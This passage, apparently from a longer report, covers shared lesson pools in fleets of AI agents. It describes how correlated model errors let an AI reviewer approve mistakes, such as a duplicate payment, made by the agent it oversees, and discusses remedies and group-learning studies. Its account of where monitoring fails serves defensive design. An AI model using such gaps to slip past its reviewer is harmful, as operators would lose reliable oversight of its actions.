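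A wrong lesson in a shared pool is this kind of common cause. Suppose the agent follows the earlier advice to send a payment again and charges the customer twice. If the reviewer has read the same lesson, it considers the second payment correct and approves it. Anyone reading the log then sees that two agents agreed, so a mistake seems less likely than if nobody had checked.

Unlike a design fault in a machine, a new lesson can also change β overnight. If one task in 20 involves a payment and the lesson causes a mistake in each one, the fleet makes about 1,000 more mistakes a day. The share of mistakes with a common cause (β) rises from 10% to more than 80%, and the reviewer approves nearly all of these common-cause mistakes. An operator who measured the reviewer's performance the week before would have no reason to expect this.

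### Language models already share mistakes

Agents would fail together to some extent even without a pool, because their models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, mostly with ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

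Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both give the right answer would be counted as sharing a mistake. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests.

Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. An agent's reviewer can make the same mistake.

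Newer models still tend to fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. So when one is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. A β of 10% may therefore be optimistic for two strong models, although this test compared judges with each other, not with an agent whose work they were reviewing.

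Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%, though it is easy to identify that model only after grading the answers. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote often discarded a correct answer.

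Sometimes every model gets a problem wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers can solve it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

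### The experiment again, with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents. Combining five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200-case test. On a million inputs, 27 of the programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

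The most common fault appeared across companies and languages. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The specification was clear on this point, so better instructions alone might not have prevented the mistake.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but one very poor program, which the other two in its group could usually outvote, accounts for more than half of all single-program failures. Voting did little to prevent failures from the shared fault. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, nearly as many as a typical faulty program.

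A pool is likely to have the same pattern. A vote among agents can remove a strange lesson that only one believes, but it will tend to keep a wrong lesson that seems natural to most of them.

### What different models add

The easiest remedy to set up is a different model for the reviewer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Changing the model therefore reduces the correlation, but most of it remains.

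Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, around 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The small models were also much less accurate. The table shows results for 400 pairs of responses. Its fourth column gives an estimate of how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as the whole group.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
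|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed group provided the most independent information, but its vote was slightly less accurate than the three leading models' vote. On a second dataset, where the leading models did worse, the mixed group was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%. An operator might therefore use a weaker model to flag cases for a closer look without giving it an equal vote.

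If two models both usually follow the lessons they read, replacing one with the other does little to prevent mistakes caused by a wrong lesson in the pool. Models do sometimes respond differently to the same text. For example, FederatedSkill's table of field names misled Kimi's agent but not GLM's.

### Reviewers that do not read the pool

A reviewer that never reads the pool can't pick up a wrong lesson from it directly, but the operator also has to keep the lesson out of the material under review. If the agent explains that it sent the payment again "because this service reports failures with the word 'error'," the reviewer has read the lesson too. The reviewer would do better to see the user's request, the agent's actions and the service's actual replies, without the agent's explanation.

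This gives up the pool's useful knowledge. A reviewer that doesn't know about the misleading 200 might approve an unpaid order, or object to correct actions that look strange to an outsider. If 1% of a fleet's 20,000 daily tasks rely on lessons from the pool, and the reviewer objects to half of them, someone has to settle 100 disputes a day.

One compromise is to review important actions twice, first without the pool and then with it. If the two verdicts differ, the system can test the lesson or ask a person. This roughly doubles the work of reviewing, so it makes more sense for payments and deletions than for formatting a report.

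### Separate pools

An operator can also divide the fleet into groups that each have their own pool. With ten groups of 100 agents, a wrong lesson reaches only a tenth of the fleet. If a failure becomes more common in one group but not in the others, it is easier to trace to that group's lessons. Separate pools also keep the whole fleet from settling on the same way of working.

Keeping separate pools slows learning. In the earlier example, the whole fleet encountered a fault affecting 1 task in 1,000 after 72 minutes on average. Each of the ten groups would need 12 hours, which is usually tolerable. For a fault affecting 1 task in a million, the average wait rises from 50 days to 500, and each group has to experience the failure itself before it learns. Separate pools therefore lose the most time on rare faults, where pooling is most valuable.

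The groups could exchange warnings about rare faults immediately and hold back other lessons until one group has tried them. If all the groups use one model, they might still invent the same wrong lesson independently, as Jayaram and colleagues' agent did on many separate tasks.

### Measuring the overlap, and checking by other means

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes judges share. An operator could do something similar with past tasks whose true outcome is known. If the reviewer approves 20 of 200 known mistakes, it misses 10% of them. The rate for the whole fleet is probably higher, because the mistakes that both agents missed are the least likely to have been discovered. The operator could also add deliberately wrong lessons to a test copy of the pool and count how often the reviewer accepts the results.

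Littlewood and Miller's work suggests checking by a method that doesn't share the agent's weakness. For payments, an ordinary accounting program could compare each confirmed order with the money received. It would detect the unpaid order and the double charge, whatever the pool contained and whichever model the agents used. Such a program works only for results it can look up, and someone has to write one for each kind of task. It may also find the mistake only after the customer has paid twice, but that is early enough to refund the money and stop the lesson from spreading further.

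## Experiments on groups: when fast copying stops the search

A shared pool can hold a fleet back even if every lesson in it is true. Suppose an agent finds a way to match an invoice with a bank payment in ten minutes and adds the method to the pool. Because it works, the other agents adopt it and stop looking for a faster one, though a six-minute method may exist. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in simulations and groups of people, and have recently begun to test language models too.

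### Exploring and exploiting

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration (trying new possibilities) from exploitation (using and refining what already works). An organization that only explores spends resources on many experiments without getting good at any method, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre method. Learning tends to favor exploitation because its rewards are quicker and more certain. People also get better at a method the more they use it, which makes an unfamiliar one look worse than it is.

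March simulated an organization whose members share a "code" of accepted beliefs, which works much like a pool. The simulated world has 30 features, each with a value of 1 or −1, and the 50 members start with random beliefs about them. In each round, a member who disagrees with the code about a feature adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁. The code learns only from members who are right about more features than it is. If *k* more of them disagree with the code about a feature than agree with it, the code changes its belief with probability

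1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*

*p*₁ sets how fast members learn from the code, and *p*₂ sets how fast the code learns from them. Eventually everyone shares the same beliefs, right or wrong, and learning stops. The final beliefs were most accurate when the code learned fast and the members learned slowly.

This is because the code can learn only from members who disagree with it. If *p*₁ is 0.1 and the code's belief stays the same, a member who disagrees has a 59% chance of still disagreeing after five rounds. If *p*₁ is 0.9, the chance is 1 in 100,000, so the code has almost no time to learn from that member. An agent pool could apply this by collecting lessons from every agent quickly but passing them on slowly. Staged releases already do part of this, although they are usually meant to catch bad lessons.

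Organizations with a mix of fast and slow learners also ended up knowing more than those where everyone learned at the average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvements, but the fast learners benefited most from them. Each member therefore does better by copying and leaving the exploring to others. An operator can solve this by assigning some agents to explore, but the users of those agents may get worse service.

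March also let the world change, giving each feature a 2% chance of flipping in every round. The code's accuracy rose at first, then fell to chance, because members who all agreed had nothing to learn from each other. Replacing about a tenth of the members with newcomers each round prevented this. The newcomers knew less on average, but their beliefs varied. New instances of an AI agent would add less variety, since they are copies of the same model. But March's members never observe the world directly, whereas an agent can notice that a method has stopped working, so a real pool should decline less than March's code did.

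### Fast sharing on hard problems

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated 100 agents trying to solve the same problem. Each solution was a string of 20 ones and zeros, and how much each digit added to the solution's score depended on several of the others. An agent could reach a solution that changing any single digit would not improve, while a much better one existed. Researchers compare such a problem to a landscape with many peaks, where someone who only walks uphill may end up on a low one.

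The agents copied a neighbor who was doing better. If no neighbor was, they changed one digit of their own solution and kept the change if it helped. In one network every agent could see every other, and in another the agents stood in a line and could see only those next to them. The fully connected agents did better at first, because a good solution reached all of them immediately. The line did better in the long run, because agents far apart had time to improve different solutions before the leading one reached them. Early copying does no such harm on a problem with a single peak, because every series of improvements leads to the same solution.

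Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) found a similar pattern among people in *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups*. Participants guessed numbers between 0 and 100, each with a hidden score, and saw their neighbors' guesses and scores. When the scores had one peak, fully connected groups found it fastest. When the scores had several peaks, groups with mostly local links and a few long-distance ones did best. When the highest peak was especially hard to find, groups with only local links did best.

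### Three pairs against a group of six

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) gave people a task that required building on earlier discoveries. The participants were 144 students in groups of six, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* Each student had 72 attempts to mix a virtual remedy from three ingredients. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures, two of which unlocked new ingredients, A1 and B1. Each of these led to its own series of better ingredients. To get past the third level, a student had to combine A3 with B3.

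In the fully connected groups, every student saw the other five students' remedies after each attempt. Each partly connected group worked as three pairs, and from the 36th attempt on, students occasionally visited another pair. *Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks, describes two such exchanges.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
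| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

If the connections made no difference, a split as uneven as the one in the last row would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 experiments. All seven groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them.

As in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, the fully connected groups led at first. Students adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts almost 70% of the time, so each group soon followed one path. The groups reached their best remedy after only 35 attempts on average. By then, going back to try the other path meant a lower score for a while, which discouraged students.

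Working in pairs didn't always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but everyone switched to the one that was ahead after they met. Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the best remedies required both paths. The experiment therefore shows that fast copying can prevent a discovery, but not how often ordinary work depends on combining methods like this.

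### When well-connected groups do better

*Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the opposite. Groups of 16 people searched a map for the point with the highest payoff, over 15 rounds. Each person could see the choices and payoffs of three others. The experiment compared eight networks that differed in the average number of steps information took to get from one person to another. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on maps with many peaks.

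Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. On Mason and Watts's map, a person could jump to any point at any time, so a single lucky guess could free a group from a low peak. In the remedy task, reaching B3 took a series of discoveries. Mason and Watts, explaining why their result differed from Lazer and Friedman's, said that people copied each other only partly and inaccurately, which kept some variety in the group. The two explanations are plausible and compatible.

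*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) cites later research that also found no single best network. One study found that the effect of a network depends on how its members learn from each other. Another found that groups can do better if they communicate only from time to time, because members explore independently in between.

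What people share also matters. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave 16-person groups a complex problem to solve. In networks where a person's contacts were also connected to each other, members gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. This suggests that a pool should treat facts and methods differently. For example, every agent should learn immediately that a payment service returns 200 for failed payments, since nobody gains by rediscovering it. A method for matching invoices could spread more slowly, giving other agents time to develop alternatives.

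In simulations of how technology develops, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found that inventions accumulate most when a population is moderately fragmented. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that with too many links everyone settles on the same solutions, while with too few nobody can combine different solutions.

The best number of links also depends on what an operator wants. In a simulation from *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links always raised the highest level of development but reduced the number of different inventions. The group's average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links. A company that needs one task done extremely well might therefore prefer more sharing than a company whose agents do many kinds of work.

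### Sixteen copies that start in the same place

He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's experiment with AI agents. They put 16 copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same eight networks, with 60 new maps of varying difficulty. Before each choice, an agent saw its own past choices and payoffs and those of its three neighbors. Each agent was instructed to maximize its own total payoff.

With the standard instructions, the agents tended to start near the center of the map, and shorter paths made no significant difference to their payoffs. The researchers then told the agents, in one added sentence, to pick their first point at random. With this change, groups with shorter paths earned significantly more, as Mason and Watts's human groups had. The added sentence also raised payoffs by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks.

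Copies of one model, then, can lack much of the variety before they share anything. Dividing such agents into groups does little good if every group starts with the same idea. The agents also copied poorly. Whether they moved close to a neighbor depended more on the neighbor's position than on its payoff. Simple statistical programs with the same information earned more than the language models.

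These results favor fast sharing, but they come from one model and from a map on which agents could jump anywhere. Well-connected human groups also did well on this kind of task. Each agent saw only three others, and even in the best-connected network, information took an average of 2.2 steps to travel between agents, compared with one step in a pool that everyone reads. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when all the agents see every result immediately.

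Language models can also settle on an option too early when they work alone. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times in a row between two other agents to do a task, one of which was better at it. Over 30 runs, each tested model usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds and kept choosing it to the end, even when it was the worse one. A standard formula that favors the option with the better record, but gives extra credit to options it has tried less, mostly settled on the better agent. If agents choose among pooled lessons as these models chose between agents, they may stay with the first method that works even when the pool offers several.

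*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of groups that include AI agents, concludes that moderately sparse networks work best because useful information still gets through while mistakes spread less. This conclusion fits the simulations better than He and colleagues' results do, so the evidence on language models is still mixed.

### When an agent pool would have this problem

The harm that Derex and Boyd found should appear in a pool only if the work allows several good methods and it is hard to get from one to another by small improvements. It also requires that agents adopt the pool's method by default and that few of them are trying anything else.

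Many lessons don't meet the first condition. A build command or an error code usually has one right answer, so there is nothing better to search for. Skills for planning a factory's output or organizing a large program are more likely to meet it, because people can do such work in very different ways.

Agents commonly copy by default. Xiong and colleagues found that they tend to repeat stored answers when tasks are similar, even if those answers are wrong. SkillClaw goes further by giving all its users the same skills. Its small nightly edits also resemble how Lazer and Friedman's agents search, and those agents can't reach a better method if the first steps toward it make results worse. The same limit might be another reason SkillClaw's later proposals all failed.

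An operator can preserve some variety by letting agents that already have a working method keep it. These agents may lose little by not using the pool, since ShareMem's users gained almost nothing from it when they already had relevant experience. Separate pools would also help, as long as the groups compare results later.

### What it costs to keep looking

A fleet can keep exploring with little extra work because only a few of its agents need to do it. Suppose a fleet matches 20,000 invoices a day, using a method from the pool that takes ten minutes per invoice. The operator assigns 400 of them (2%) to agents that work without that method, and these invoices take five minutes longer on average. The search adds 2,000 minutes of work a day, or 14,000 a week.

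Suppose also that, if a six-minute method exists, each of these attempts has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. The fleet would then find it about twice a day. Once every agent used it, the fleet would save 80,000 minutes a day, or 2.4 million over 30 days. A week's search is therefore worthwhile if the chance that such a method exists is more than about 0.6%. An agent working alone on 20 invoices a day would need ten days on average to find the method, and would then save only 80 minutes a day.

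This assumes that the 400 attempts differ. If the agents all start with the same idea, as He and colleagues' agents did, hundreds of attempts may be worth little more than one. The operator could use several models or tell each agent to try a different approach. The operator also withholds a lesson from 50 agents to measure its effect, and those agents could do some of this exploring.

To identify better methods, the pool should also record how long each task took and what it cost, not just whether it succeeded. A system that records only success or failure would rate the six-minute and ten-minute methods equally, and might discard the faster one as a duplicate. If a new method looks promising but does slightly worse at first, the operator could let a few agents work on it for a while before comparing it with the old one.
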